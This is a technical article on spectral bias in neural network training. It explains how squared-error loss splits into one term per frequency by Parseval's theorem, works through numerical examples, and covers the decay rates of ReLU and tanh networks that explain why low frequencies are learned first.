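# Spectral bias and the Fourier interpretation of squared-error loss in neural network training

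## What it means for a network to learn low frequencies first

Spectral bias, or the frequency principle, is the tendency of neural networks to fit the slowly varying part of a target function before the rapidly varying part when gradient descent trains them. A curve made of three waves is enough to see it:

$$f(x) = \sin(x) + \sin(3x) + \sin(5x).$$

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, trained a network with 8,000 hidden units to reproduce the sum of sin(x), sin(3x) and sin(5x) from 201 evenly spaced samples between −3.14 and 3.14. The network matched sin(x) very quickly, sin(3x) much more slowly, and sin(5x) last. The three waves have equal height, so their size does not explain this order. If training stops early, the output looks like sin(x) alone and misses the other bumps in the data. Xu, Zhang and Luo (2022), in *Overview frequency principle/spectral bias in deep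 learning*, report the same order for a deeper network and add that reproducing it depends little on the randomness in training or the learning rate.

### The network, the residual and the loss

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. With one hidden layer and a single input it has the form

$$h(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j x + b_j),$$

where σ, the activation function, is some fixed bent curve. Common choices are tanh, which is S-shaped, and the ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones alone. Each term in the sum is one copy of that bend, stretched by $w_j$, shifted by $b_j$ and scaled by $a_j$. With 8,000 hidden units this comes to about 24,000 parameters for 201 data points. A deep network feeds the outputs of one such layer into the next.

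Training needs a number to reduce. The residual is the network's output minus the target at each input, $r(x_i) = h(x_i) - f(x_i)$, and the squared-error loss (MSE) is the average of its square over the $n$ data points:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} r(x_i)^2.$$

Gradient descent repeatedly computes how $L$ changes with each parameter and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers $L$. With parameters θ and learning rate η, each step is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$. Frequency does not appear in this rule, but spectral bias means that the low-frequency part of the residual disappears first. If the output starts near zero, the residual starts near the negative of the target, and once the network has matched sin(x), the residual is −sin(3x) − sin(5x).

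Classifiers usually train on a different loss. A network that sorts pictures into ten classes produces ten raw outputs, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With only two classes, a single logit and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ are enough to give the class probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p_c$ over the data, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of each example's correct class. With two classes, if the correct logit is 2 higher than the other, the probability is 0.88 and the example's loss is 0.13. If it is 4 higher, they are 0.98 and 0.02.

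*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains that the negative log-probability of the data becomes squared error (up to constants) under Gaussian noise around the network's output, and cross-entropy under softmax probabilities. Squared error gives each output a target value, and the residual is the distance from it. Cross-entropy with definite labels sets no such target for the logits, so the loss keeps shrinking as the correct logit's lead grows but never reaches zero.

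### Fourier coefficients

A Fourier coefficient measures how much of one frequency a function contains. For evenly spaced samples, the discrete Fourier transform computes it as

$$\hat f_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} f(x_j)\,e^{-2\pi i jk/n},$$

where $k$ counts complete cycles across the sampled interval and $i$ is the square root of −1. The exponential is a wave with $k$ cycles. The formula multiplies the samples by that wave and takes the average. Where the samples rise and fall in step with the wave the products add up, and otherwise they mostly cancel. The result is a complex number: its size gives the strength of the wave and its angle gives the phase, meaning where the crests fall. Since the interval from −3.14 to 3.14 holds almost exactly one cycle of sin(x), the three-wave target has peaks at $k$ = 1, 3 and 5 (with mirror images at −1, −3 and −5) and almost nothing elsewhere.

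Because the transform is linear, the residual's coefficient at $k$ is just $\hat h_k - \hat f_k$. Dividing its size by the size of the target's coefficient gives the relative error at a frequency:

$$\Delta_F(k) = \frac{|\hat h_k - \hat f_k|}{|\hat f_k|}.$$

This equals 1 when the output contains none of the wave, and 0 when it contains the wave at the right height and phase. In the example, "low frequencies first" means exactly that $\Delta_F(1)$ falls towards zero before $\Delta_F(3)$, and $\Delta_F(3)$ before $\Delta_F(5)$. The division matters because most real targets have small coefficients at high frequencies. The undivided errors there are small before training begins, so a network could appear to have learned a component that it had left at zero.

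### Response frequency and image frequency

The word "frequency" has one meaning for a function of one variable but two for images, and Xu and colleagues distinguish between them. Their example is a classifier of handwritten digits that is given only zeros and ones. It is a function $f(x_1,\dots,x_{784})$ of the brightness of the 784 pixels in a picture, and its output should be 0 or 1.

Image frequency describes how fast brightness changes between neighbouring pixels in one picture. A blank picture contains only the zero frequency, and a sharp edge adds high ones. Response frequency describes how fast the classifier's output changes as its input changes, for instance as a single pixel gets brighter while the other 783 stay fixed. Each response frequency is therefore a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel. If the classifier's function has a lot of weight at frequencies with a large entry for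 some pixel, a small change in that pixel may change the output a lot. Xu and colleagues connect this sensitivity with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them.

Spectral bias concerns response frequency, which is how rapidly a network's output varies as its input changes. It does not imply that a classifier learns blurry shapes before sharp edges. A classifier could depend entirely on fine texture and still be a low-frequency function if its output changes gradually as the texture gets stronger.

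The two meanings coincide in one setting, where a network is trained to reproduce a single photograph. The input is a pixel's position and the output is its brightness, so the function being fitted is the picture itself. Xu and colleagues show a network doing this for a photograph of a cameraman. The output is coarse at step 80 and has much more detail by step 58,000. This is a real case of spectral bias, but it is easy to over-generalise from because it looks like evidence of how networks process images.

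Recent work does not always distinguish response frequency from image frequency. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) introduces spectral bias in terms of target functions, then measures it in cycles per pixel of generated images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites the theory of low-frequency functions as background to experiments on the frequency components of images. The two quantities can interact. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021), which calls response frequency "function frequency", found that classifiers of small photographs most readily learned functions of the low image frequencies that dominate natural images. This is an experimental finding and does not follow from the definitions alone.

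Nobody can compute the full response-frequency spectrum of an image classifier with 784 input dimensions, because even two sample points along each dimension would require $2^{784}$ evaluations. Measurements on real data therefore have to use a few directions or a coarse summary.

### Two names and one puzzle

Two groups reported the effect within weeks of each other in 2018. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) named it spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, which first appeared in June 2018. Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) named it the Frequency Principle, or F-Principle, in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, submitted on 3 July, and acknowledged the other group's similar result in a footnote. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) credits them with independent discoveries, and the names now mean the same thing. Xu's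 group included the word "often" in their statement of the principle, and that qualifier is needed. Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, prove a version for models that are linear in their parameters and stress that it does not make lower frequencies converge faster in every case.

Both groups started from the same puzzle about generalisation, the ability of a trained network to do well on examples it has not seen. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) had trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A network with 1.6 million parameters learned the random labels perfectly, but its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached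 100% on the training set, but scored 85.75% on new images without any of the usual methods for preventing overfitting. Adding two of those methods, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, raised the score only to 89.05%. So the network was able to memorise the training set, and something other than those methods led it to solutions that also worked on new images.

Spectral bias was a candidate explanation for why networks generalize. Xu and colleagues argued in 2018 that a finite sample determines a function only up to a certain frequency. With evenly spaced points, a wave that completes more than half a cycle between neighbouring samples is indistinguishable from a slower one, which is called aliasing. Countless functions therefore pass through the same points but differ above the limit. A network that starts out smooth and fits low frequencies first will tend to keep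 the undetermined part small. This is usually a good guess, because natural images and sounds also have little power at high frequencies.

They used the same reasoning to explain early stopping, which means ending training before the training loss reaches its minimum. They trained a network on 300 noisy samples of a sine wave rounded into steps. Its error on test data fell and then rose again. When that error was lowest, the network had captured the main peak of the spectrum but little of the high-frequency noise.

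The bias towards low frequencies also explains when networks generalise badly, as they do on the parity function. This function multiplies inputs that are each −1 or 1, so flipping any one input flips the output, and its power is concentrated at high frequencies. In their 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 points of the ten-input version. The sparse sample created false low frequencies through aliasing. The network learned these, and its output over all 1,024 points had the wrong spectrum at almost every frequency.

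Initial weights matter too. In the 2018 experiments, a network whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 10 fitted the training data as well as one with a standard deviation of 0.1, but it clearly overfitted. This is probably because its output already fluctuated strongly before training, and nothing in the data removed the fluctuations between the training points. The argument therefore depends on the network's initial output being smooth as well as on the network learning low frequencies first.

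It is still unclear how much of generalisation spectral bias explains. Learning low frequencies first does not limit what a network eventually learns, and Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted random labels with only a small constant factor more training time. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) calls the principle a partial explanation, which seems about right. Wilson holds that generalisation in large models needs no special theory, only a flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions, such as a high-order polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher terms. A preference for low frequencies would fit that description. *Memorization in image classification* (2026), however, still describes generalisation as a central puzzle of the field.

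The order in which a network learns frequencies also needs explaining. Not all iterative methods fit low frequencies first. When Xu and colleagues solved a Poisson equation with both a network and the Jacobi method, a classical iterative solver, the Jacobi method removed the high-frequency error first. Squared error cannot produce the order by itself either, because by Parseval's theorem it weights an error of a given size equally at every frequency. This leaves open what squared error does contribute, and which properties of the network make it fit low frequencies faster than high ones. Xu and colleagues also saw low frequencies learned first with cross-entropy, which does not weight frequencies equally in this way, so it is unclear how much of an explanation based on squared error would still apply.

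## Splitting squared error into one term per frequency

On evenly spaced data, the squared-error loss is exactly a sum of terms, one for each frequency in the residual, so we can track the error at each frequency separately. This follows from Parseval's theorem, which equates the average squared value of a function with the sum of the squared sizes of its Fourier coefficients.

### Deriving the identity

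Write $r_j$ for the residual at sample $j$, with $j$ running from 0 to $n-1$, and $\hat r_k$ for its Fourier coefficient at frequency $k$, as the discrete Fourier transform defines it. The proof needs one fact about sampled waves. Multiply the wave with $k$ cycles by the complex conjugate of the wave with $l$ cycles, where $k$ and $l$ also run from 0 to $n-1$, and average over the samples:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{2\pi i jk/n}\,e^{-2\pi i jl/n} = \frac1n\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} z^j, \qquad z = e^{2\pi i (k-l)/n}.$$

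If $k = l$, then $z = 1$ and the average is 1. If $k \neq l$, the sum is a geometric series equal to $(1-z^n)/(1-z)$. Since $z^n = e^{2\pi i(k-l)} = 1$, the numerator is zero and the denominator is not, so the average is 0. Waves whose product averages to zero in this way are called orthogonal, the equivalent of being at right angles.

There are $n$ of these waves and $n$ samples, so every list of $n$ residuals is a sum of the waves, with the Fourier coefficients as the weights:

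$$r_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\hat r_k\,e^{2\pi i jk/n}.$$

Substituting this sum into the average square gives

$$\frac1n\sum_j |r_j|^2 = \sum_k\sum_l \hat r_k\,\overline{\hat r_l}\left(\frac1n\sum_j e^{2\pi i j(k-l)/n}\right) = \sum_k |\hat r_k|^2.$$

The double sum has $n^2$ terms, but the bracket is zero in all of them except the $n$ terms with $k = l$. The left-hand side is the squared-error loss, so

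$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} L(k), \qquad L(k) = |\hat r_k|^2 = |\hat h_k - \hat f_k|^2.$$

The loss at frequency $k$, $L(k)$, depends on phase as well as height. If the output contains a wave of the right height but with crests where the target has troughs, then $\hat h_k = -\hat f_k$ and $L(k) = 4|\hat f_k|^2$, which is four times the loss from leaving the wave out.

In terms of the relative error, $L(k) = |\hat f_k|^2\,\Delta_F(k)^2$. The loss treats absolute errors of equal size the same at every frequency, but it weights relative errors by the target's power at that frequency, $|\hat f_k|^2$. If a target's coefficient at a high frequency is a hundredth the size of its coefficient at a low one, missing the high frequency completely adds a ten-thousandth as much to the loss as missing the low one.

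### The version for integrals

For a function known over a whole period, rather than at sample points, the average becomes an integral and $k$ runs over all the whole numbers:

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}|r(x)|^2\,dx = \sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}|\hat r_k|^2.$$

On the whole real line the frequency varies continuously, and both sides are integrals:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|r(x)|^2\,dx = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|\hat r(k)|^2\,dk, \qquad \hat r(k) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} r(x)\,e^{-2\pi i kx}\,dx.$$

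Theoretical work on spectral bias mostly uses this last form, also called Plancherel's theorem. Xu and colleagues define $L(k)$ with an extra factor of ½ and integrate it over all frequencies. Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, do the same and say that the total is exactly the usual squared error.

The squared error integrated over inputs and the squared error integrated over frequencies differ by a factor of $2\pi$, because the paper's formula for the transform of a tanh network uses a convention without $2\pi$ in the exponent. This is harmless, since a constant factor only rescales the learning rate. A bigger idealisation is that the integral covers inputs from minus infinity to infinity, while training data cover a finite range. A tanh network levels off far from the data, usually at a value other than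 the target's, which makes the squared error over the whole line infinite.

The loss over positions and the loss over frequencies agree when the integrals cover unbounded domains. When both integrals are cut to finite limits, gradient descent follows a different path on each loss, according to a theorem in *Pseudo-differential-enhanced physics-informed neural networks* (2026), which concerns networks trained to satisfy differential equations. The discrete identity avoids this problem because both of its sums are finite from the start.

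### An example with eight points

Take eight evenly spaced points on one period, $x_j = j\pi/4$, and suppose that the residual is $\sin(x) + 0.5\sin(3x)$.

| $j$ | $\sin(x)$ | $0.5\sin(3x)$ | residual | residual squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.354 | 1.061 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.707 | 0.354 | 1.061 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.707 | −0.354 | −1.061 | 1.125 |
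| 6 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | −0.707 | −0.354 | −1.061 | 1.125 |

The last column adds up to 5, so the mean square is 5/8 = 0.625.

The Fourier coefficients give the same loss. A real sine wave combines two complex waves turning in opposite directions, $\sin(x) = (e^{ix} - e^{-ix})/2i$, so it has one coefficient at $k = 1$ and another at $k = -1$. On eight points, $k = -1$ has the same samples as $k = 7$, so the second coefficient appears at $k = 7$ in the transform. Each of the two coefficients has size 0.5 and contributes 0.25 to the loss, so frequency 1 contributes 0.5. The other wave is half as high, so its coefficients, at $k = 3$ and $k = 5$, have size 0.25 and contribute 0.0625 each, or 0.125 together. The total is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625.

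It is easy to lose a factor here. Anyone who adds up only the positive frequencies gets 0.3125, half the true loss. The scaling of the transform is another trap, since three conventions are in common use:

| Factor in front of the transform | Size of coefficient at $k=1$ | Sum of squared sizes | Divide by this to get the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| $1/\sqrt n$ | 1.414 | 5 | 8 |
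| none | 4 | 40 | 64 |

Many software libraries leave the factor out by default. Smith (2007) points out in *Normalized DFT* that only the $1/\sqrt n$ version is a pure rotation of the list of samples, which preserves lengths. With the $1/n$ version, Parseval's theorem gives the mean square without further division. A wrong factor makes losses from different sample sizes impossible to compare, but it does not change the order in which the errors at different frequencies shrink.

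### Why the square matters

Xu and colleagues contrast squared error, which "possesses a natural Fourier domain interpretation by the Parseval's theorem", with cross-entropy, which has no such split. Squared error splits this way because it is quadratic in the residual. Squaring a sum of waves produces each wave times itself and each wave times every other wave, and orthogonality makes the products of different waves sum to zero. In the example, the cross term $\sin(x)\sin(3x)$ has the values 0, 0.5, −1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, −1 and 0.5 at the eight points, which add up to zero.

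Other powers do not have this property. Flipping the sign of the second wave changes the residual to $\sin(x) - 0.5\sin(3x)$. Both waves keep their heights, and the mean square is still 0.625, but the mean absolute value falls from 0.655 to 0.552 and the mean fourth power rises from 0.648 to 1.273. Under either of these losses, the contribution of an error at frequency 3 depends on the error at frequency 1, so the total cannot be a sum of separate terms $L(k)$. With fourth powers, this dependence comes from products such as $\sin^3(x)\sin(3x)$, which have a nonzero average because three factors of frequency 1 combine with one of frequency 3 to leave a constant.

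The same split holds in any orthonormal basis, meaning any complete set of orthogonal patterns that each have an average square of 1. The derivation used no other property of sines and cosines. DSPRelated's *Power Theorem* explains this geometrically by treating a signal and its normalised spectrum as coordinates of one object along two different sets of axes. The object's length does not depend on which set is used.

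This freedom is useful because the natural patterns for a particular network or dataset may not be waves. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) expands the residual in the orthonormal eigenfunctions of an operator, which are patterns that the operator only rescales. Fourier waves are one example. The paper defines spectral bias as faster decay of the lower-frequency coefficients.

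The split gives each pattern equal weight only if the patterns are on the same scale. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) studies networks that take a whole function as input and return another function. It splits their error into one loss per mode, weighted by the square of the mode's singular value, which measures the mode's size in the data. These modes are not Fourier waves. The weighting in the loss then competes with the network's spectral bias. To isolate spectral bias, the paper uses synthetic data in which the first mode's weight is only about 1.08 times the fifth's. A Fourier basis doesn't need this adjustment, because by Parseval's theorem squared error weights every frequency equally.

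### When the split is exact

Three things have to hold: the points are evenly spaced, they cover a whole period, and the loss uses all of them.

The geometric series cancels because the data points are evenly spaced. With irregular gaps, the products of different waves no longer average to zero, so the cross terms remain. The sum over frequencies then matches the integral only up to an error. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) treats this as quadrature error, the error of replacing an integral with a sum.

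Parseval's theorem still holds without the whole-period condition, but it can assign squared error to the wrong frequencies. Smith (2007), in *Orthogonality of Sinusoids*, notes that sampled waves are exactly orthogonal only if each completes a whole number of cycles over the samples. A residual of $\sin(1.5x)$ on the eight points completes one and a half cycles. Its mean square is 0.5, and its eight squared coefficients still add up to 0.5, but about 0.25 appears at frequency 1, 0.18 at frequency 2 and the remaining 0.06 or so at frequencies 0, 3 and 4.

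This spreading is called spectral leakage, and according to DSPRelated's *Derivation of the Discrete Fourier Transform (DFT)*, its peak does not fall as the number of samples grows. Leakage matters for spectral bias because a large low-frequency error can leak into the high frequencies and look like a failure to learn them.

The three-wave experiment of Xu and colleagues nearly satisfies this condition. Their 201 points include both ends of the interval from −3.14 to 3.14, and the transform treats the list as if it repeated one step after the last point. Over those 201 steps, $\sin(x)$ completes about 1.004 cycles and $\sin(5x)$ about 5.02. The resulting leakage is small enough to ignore next to peaks of equal height.

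The exact split requires the loss to use all the data, so it does not hold for mini-batches, the random subsets that most large-scale training uses for each step. Suppose a batch contains only the even-numbered points of the example. At those points $\sin(3x)$ equals $-\sin(x)$, so the two waves partly cancel and the batch loss is 0.125. At the odd-numbered points $\sin(3x)$ equals $\sin(x)$, so the waves reinforce each other and the batch loss is 1.125. The separate terms are 0.5 and 0.125 in both batches, but the even batch adds a cross term of −0.5 and the odd batch adds one of +0.5. These cross terms cancel when the two losses are averaged, which gives 0.625 again. Mini-batch training therefore follows the split on average but not at each step. Xu and colleagues used the full set of points at every step for the three-wave curve, so the problem does not arise there.

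Even when the split is exact, it covers only the sampled points. Because of aliasing, a residual of $\sin(9x)$ counts towards $L(1)$ on the eight points. Real datasets such as collections of photographs do not lie on a grid, so the identity can guide what to measure but cannot be applied to them directly.

### Why the loss sets no order

To see what the equal weighting of frequencies means for training, leave the network out and let gradient descent adjust the output values themselves, as if each $h(x_j)$ were a free parameter. The derivative of the loss with respect to $h(x_j)$ is $2r_j/n$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the residual to

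$$r_j \leftarrow \left(1 - \frac{2\eta}{n}\right) r_j.$$

Every residual shrinks by the same factor. The Fourier transform is linear, so every coefficient does too:

$$\hat r_k \leftarrow \left(1 - \frac{2\eta}{n}\right)\hat r_k \quad\text{for every } k.$$

With eight points and $\eta = 0.4$, each step multiplies the residual by 0.9. After ten steps the residual in the example is $0.349\sin(x) + 0.174\sin(3x)$, which has the same shape as the initial residual at about a third of the height. If the output starts at zero, the relative error is 0.349 at both frequencies, so neither is learned before the other.

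Undivided losses can hide this. In the first step, $L(1)$ (counting both of its coefficients) drops from 0.5 to 0.405 and $L(3)$ from 0.125 to 0.101. The drop in $L(1)$ is four times as large only because $L(1)$ started four times as large, so a plot of $L(k)$ would suggest a bias that doesn't exist.

It also follows that moving an unweighted squared error into Fourier space does nothing. Several groups who wanted sharper predictions have worked this out. Yan, Foo and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Amplitude and Correlation Loss*, forecast rainfall from radar images and wanted their network to keep fine detail. They prove that squared error between the Fourier transforms of the forecast and the truth has the same value as ordinary squared error and the same gradient at every pixel, and conclude that using it would not affect the model's performance. *FreDN* (2025), on forecasting time series,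 derives the same gradient up to a constant. Because the gradients agree at the output, they agree for every parameter behind it. (The frequencies in these two papers run across the pixels or time steps of one prediction, so they are not response frequencies. The identity applies to any evenly spaced list of numbers and covers both.)

A Fourier loss makes a difference only if it departs from the plain sum of squares, for instance by giving some frequencies more weight. Yan and colleagues compared the sizes of the coefficients but ignored their phases. On a dataset of randomly moving digits, a network trained with this loss alone produced no meaningful output, because the loss contained no information about where the digits should be. The researchers had to add a second loss term for the overall structure of the image.

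*The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* (2025) gives good evidence that the choice of loss can affect which frequencies a network gets right, but it does not show that squared error prefers low ones. The paper trained a Transformer, a standard network for sequences, to predict the next 200 points of a sum of sine waves from the previous 200. Under ordinary squared error, the predictions had roughly the right period but also spurious high frequencies. When the loss compared amplitudes and phases instead, the predictions nearly overlapped the true curve. The paper attributes the failure to squared error, where others had attributed it to the network's spectral bias. But the change to frequency coordinates cannot have caused the improvement, since it is a rotation, and the paper itself shows that such rotations leave squared error and its gradient unchanged. The improvement more likely came from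 penalizing amplitudes and phases, which are not linear functions of the output, so that the network was trained on a different loss.

The order must therefore come from how the parameters determine the outputs, which the free-output calculation left out. Gradient descent changes the parameters, and each parameter affects the output at many inputs at once. Zhang starts the analysis from this step in the lecture slides *Frequency Principle/Spectral Bias* (2025), differentiating each $L(k)$ with respect to the network's parameters.

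A model with just two parameters is enough to produce an order. Let the target be $\sin(x) + \sin(3x)$ and the model

$$h(x) = a\sin(x) + 0.2\,b\sin(3x).$$

On the eight points the loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2 + \tfrac12(0.2b-1)^2$, which weights the two frequencies equally. But $b$ must change five times as much as $a$ to reduce the error by the same amount, and for equal errors its gradient is a fifth as large, so the error at frequency 3 shrinks 25 times more slowly. With a learning rate of 0.5, the error at frequency 1 halves at every step and the error at frequency 3 falls by 2%. After ten steps the relative errors are 0.001 and 0.82. If the factor 0.2 is moved to the $\sin(x)$ term, the error at frequency 3 shrinks faster instead, even though the target and the squared-error loss are the same.

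Real networks tend towards the first arrangement. Rahaman and colleagues found a sign of this in trained networks. When they perturbed the parameters at random, the low-frequency components of the output were more robust than the high-frequency ones. *How You Start Matters for Generalization* (2022) offers a proof of spectral bias for any parameterised function trained by gradient-based methods, with very weak conditions on the network. But the two-parameter model with its factor moved is also a parameterised function, and it learns frequency 3 first. So the theorem presumably limits how fast very high frequencies can change and cannot determine the order in which any two given frequencies are learned. Predicting that order requires properties specific to neural networks, starting with the shape of the activation function.

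## Predicting the order from the smoothness of the network

The smoother a function is, the faster its Fourier coefficients shrink as the frequency rises. Three papers from 2019 use this fact to derive spectral bias. When gradient descent changes a parameter, the network's output changes by a fairly smooth function, which has little high-frequency power. Each step should therefore change the low-frequency part of the residual more than the high-frequency part. The papers differ in what kind of network they cover and in how much they prove.

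With the Fourier transform written as

$$\hat f(k) = \int f(x)\,e^{-ikx}\,dx,$$

the wave sin(3x) has frequency 3.

### ReLU networks have straight pieces

A ReLU network is a linear function of its input as long as no unit switches on or off. Its output is therefore continuous and piecewise linear, with one linear function on each of the flat-sided regions that make up the input space.

With a single input, the graph is a chain of straight segments. Suppose the corners are at $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and the slope changes by $c_j$ at corner $j$. The second derivative is zero except for a spike of size $c_j$ at each corner. Since differentiating twice multiplies the Fourier transform by $-k^2$,

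$$\hat h(k) = -\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_j c_j\,e^{-ikx_j} \qquad (k \neq 0).$$

The sum is at most the total of the $|c_j|$ for every frequency $k$, so the Fourier coefficients fall at least as fast as $1/k^2$.

Rahaman and colleagues extend the calculation to any number of inputs $d$, and to any width and depth. The frequency is now a list of $d$ numbers $\mathbf k$ with length $k$, and their Theorem 1 gives

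$$\hat h(\mathbf k) = \frac{C_1}{k^2}+\frac{C_2}{k^3}+\dots+\frac{C_d}{k^{d+1}} \qquad (\mathbf k \neq 0).$$

The numerators $C_n$ depend on the parameters and on $\mathbf k$, but stay bounded as $k$ grows. Each $C_n$ is zero unless $\mathbf k$ is perpendicular to some $(d-n)$-dimensional face of a region. Every direction counts as perpendicular to a corner point, which has dimension zero, so the $k^{-d-1}$ term is always present, and in almost every direction it is the only term. The slowest decay, $k^{-2}$, occurs only in directions perpendicular to the $(d-1)$-dimensional faces, which separate neighbouring regions.

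With two inputs, the regions are polygons, and it is easier to see why direction matters. If the crests of a wave run parallel to an edge, the phase is the same all along the edge, so the contributions add up and the decay is $k^{-2}$. If the crests cross the edge at an angle, the contributions cancel except at the two ends, which reduces the result by another factor of $k$ and gives $k^{-3}$. For a classifier with 784 input pixels, the two extremes are $k^{-2}$ and $k^{-785}$. The fast decay starts only when the wavelength is short compared with the regions, and a large network can have many small regions.

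The rate depends on the pieces being straight. The function $\sqrt{|x|}$ is continuous, and smooth everywhere except at zero, but its transform decays only as $k^{-1.5}$.

### Slopes and weights

The numerators in Theorem 1 are at most $N_f L_f$, where $N_f$ is the number of linear regions and $L_f$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, its steepest slope. The steepest slope is in turn limited by the weights. For $H$ hidden layers with $d_1,\dots,d_H$ units,

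$$L_f \le \prod_{l=1}^{H+1}\|W^{(l)}\| \le \|\theta\|_\infty^{H+1}\,\sqrt d\,\prod_{l=1}^{H} d_l.$$

Here $\|W^{(l)}\|$ is the spectral norm of layer $l$'s weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and $\|\theta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any parameter.

Rahaman and colleagues' first explanation is that high frequencies need steep slopes, and a network that starts out flat takes time to become steep because gradient descent can only increase the weights gradually. In the three-wave target, sin(x) has a maximum slope of 1. Adding sin(3x) raises the maximum to 4, and adding sin(5x) raises it to 9. The explanation assumes that the target is steeper than the untrained network. In their experiments, the spectral norms of the layers rose as the network fitted higher frequencies.

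This explanation has two weaknesses. First, the bound is very loose. For a single input, six hidden layers of 256 units and a largest parameter of 0.1, the right-hand side is about 28 million. Second, a wave's slope depends on its height as well as its frequency. The wave 0.1 sin(5x) has a maximum slope of 0.5, so a slope limit that allowed the network to learn sin(x) would not exclude it. Rahaman and colleagues tested equal heights and heights that increased with frequency, and in both cases the higher-frequency waves were also steeper. A target whose wave heights fall as $1/k$ with frequency $k$ would be a harder test, because all its waves have the same maximum slope.

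### A limit on how fast the residual can change

Their second explanation bounds the speed of learning directly. In the formula for one input, a parameter can affect $\hat h(k)$ by changing a slope or moving a corner. Changing $c_j$ has an effect proportional to $1/k^2$. Moving $x_j$ brings down a factor of $k$ from the exponent, so its effect is proportional to $1/k$. Differentiating by a parameter therefore slows the decay in $k$ by at most one power.

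The same holds in general. If $\hat h$ decays as $k^{-\Delta-1}$ in some direction, with $\Delta$ between 1 and $d$, its derivative with respect to the parameters decays at least as fast as $k^{-\Delta}$. The target is fixed, so the residual changes exactly as fast as the output:

$$\left|\frac{d\hat r(\mathbf k)}{dt}\right| = \left|\frac{d\hat h(\mathbf k)}{dt}\right| \le \left|\frac{\partial\hat h(\mathbf k)}{\partial\theta}\right|\left|\frac{d\theta}{dt}\right| = O(k^{-\Delta}).$$

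This is equation 9 of the paper, where $O(k^{-\Delta})$ means at most a constant times $k^{-\Delta}$. The last factor, $|d\theta/dt|$, is the learning rate times the gradient of the whole loss. It is the same for every $k$, so only the first factor depends on frequency.

For a target made of waves of equal amplitude, this limits how fast the network can learn the high-frequency ones. For many other targets it doesn't, because it limits the absolute change in each coefficient and not the relative error. Suppose the target is itself a curve with corners, so that its coefficients fall as $k^{-2}$. In one dimension, the limit on the change falls only as $k^{-1}$. The limit on the relative change therefore grows in proportion to $k$, which allows high frequencies to be learned faster than low ones.

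### One hidden layer of tanh units

The tanh function has no corners, so its Fourier transform decays exponentially. Xu and colleagues use this decay to compare two given frequencies.

For positive $w$ and $k$, the Fourier transform of tanh(wx + b) has size

$$\frac{2\pi}{w}\cdot\frac{1}{e^{\pi k/2w}-e^{-\pi k/2w}},$$

which is close to $(2\pi/w)\,e^{-\pi k/2w}$ when $w$ is small. The unit's output rises over a distance of about $1/w$, and a wave much shorter than that mostly averages out.

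Now take the loss at one frequency, $L(k) = \tfrac12|\hat r(k)|^2$, and write the residual's coefficient as $A(k)e^{i\phi(k)}$, with size $A$ and phase $\phi$. Differentiating with respect to the height $a_j$ of unit $j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L(k)}{\partial a_j} = \frac{2\pi}{w_j}\,A(k)\,\sin\!\left(\frac{b_jk}{w_j}-\phi(k)\right)\frac{1}{e^{\pi k/2w_j}-e^{-\pi k/2w_j}}.$$

So the gradient depends on how much error remains at $k$, on whether the unit's phase fits that error, and on a fraction that shrinks exponentially with $k/w_j$. The gradients for $w_j$ and $b_j$ contain the same fraction with different terms in front. For small weights, all three have the form

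$$\left|\frac{\partial L(k)}{\partial\theta_{lj}}\right| \approx A(k)\,e^{-\pi k/2|w_j|}\,F_{lj}(k),$$

where $F_{lj}$ collects the remaining terms.

The table compares frequencies 1 and 3 when their errors are equal, ignoring their phases. The two ratio columns use the full fraction and show how many times larger the gradient from frequency 1 is than the gradient from frequency 3.

| $w$ | $e^{-\pi k/2w}$ at $k=1$ | $e^{-\pi k/2w}$ at $k=3$ | ratio for the height $a$ | ratio for the shift $b$ |
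|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ | 4.4 × 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.00008 | 536 | 179 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.009 | 24 | 8.1 |
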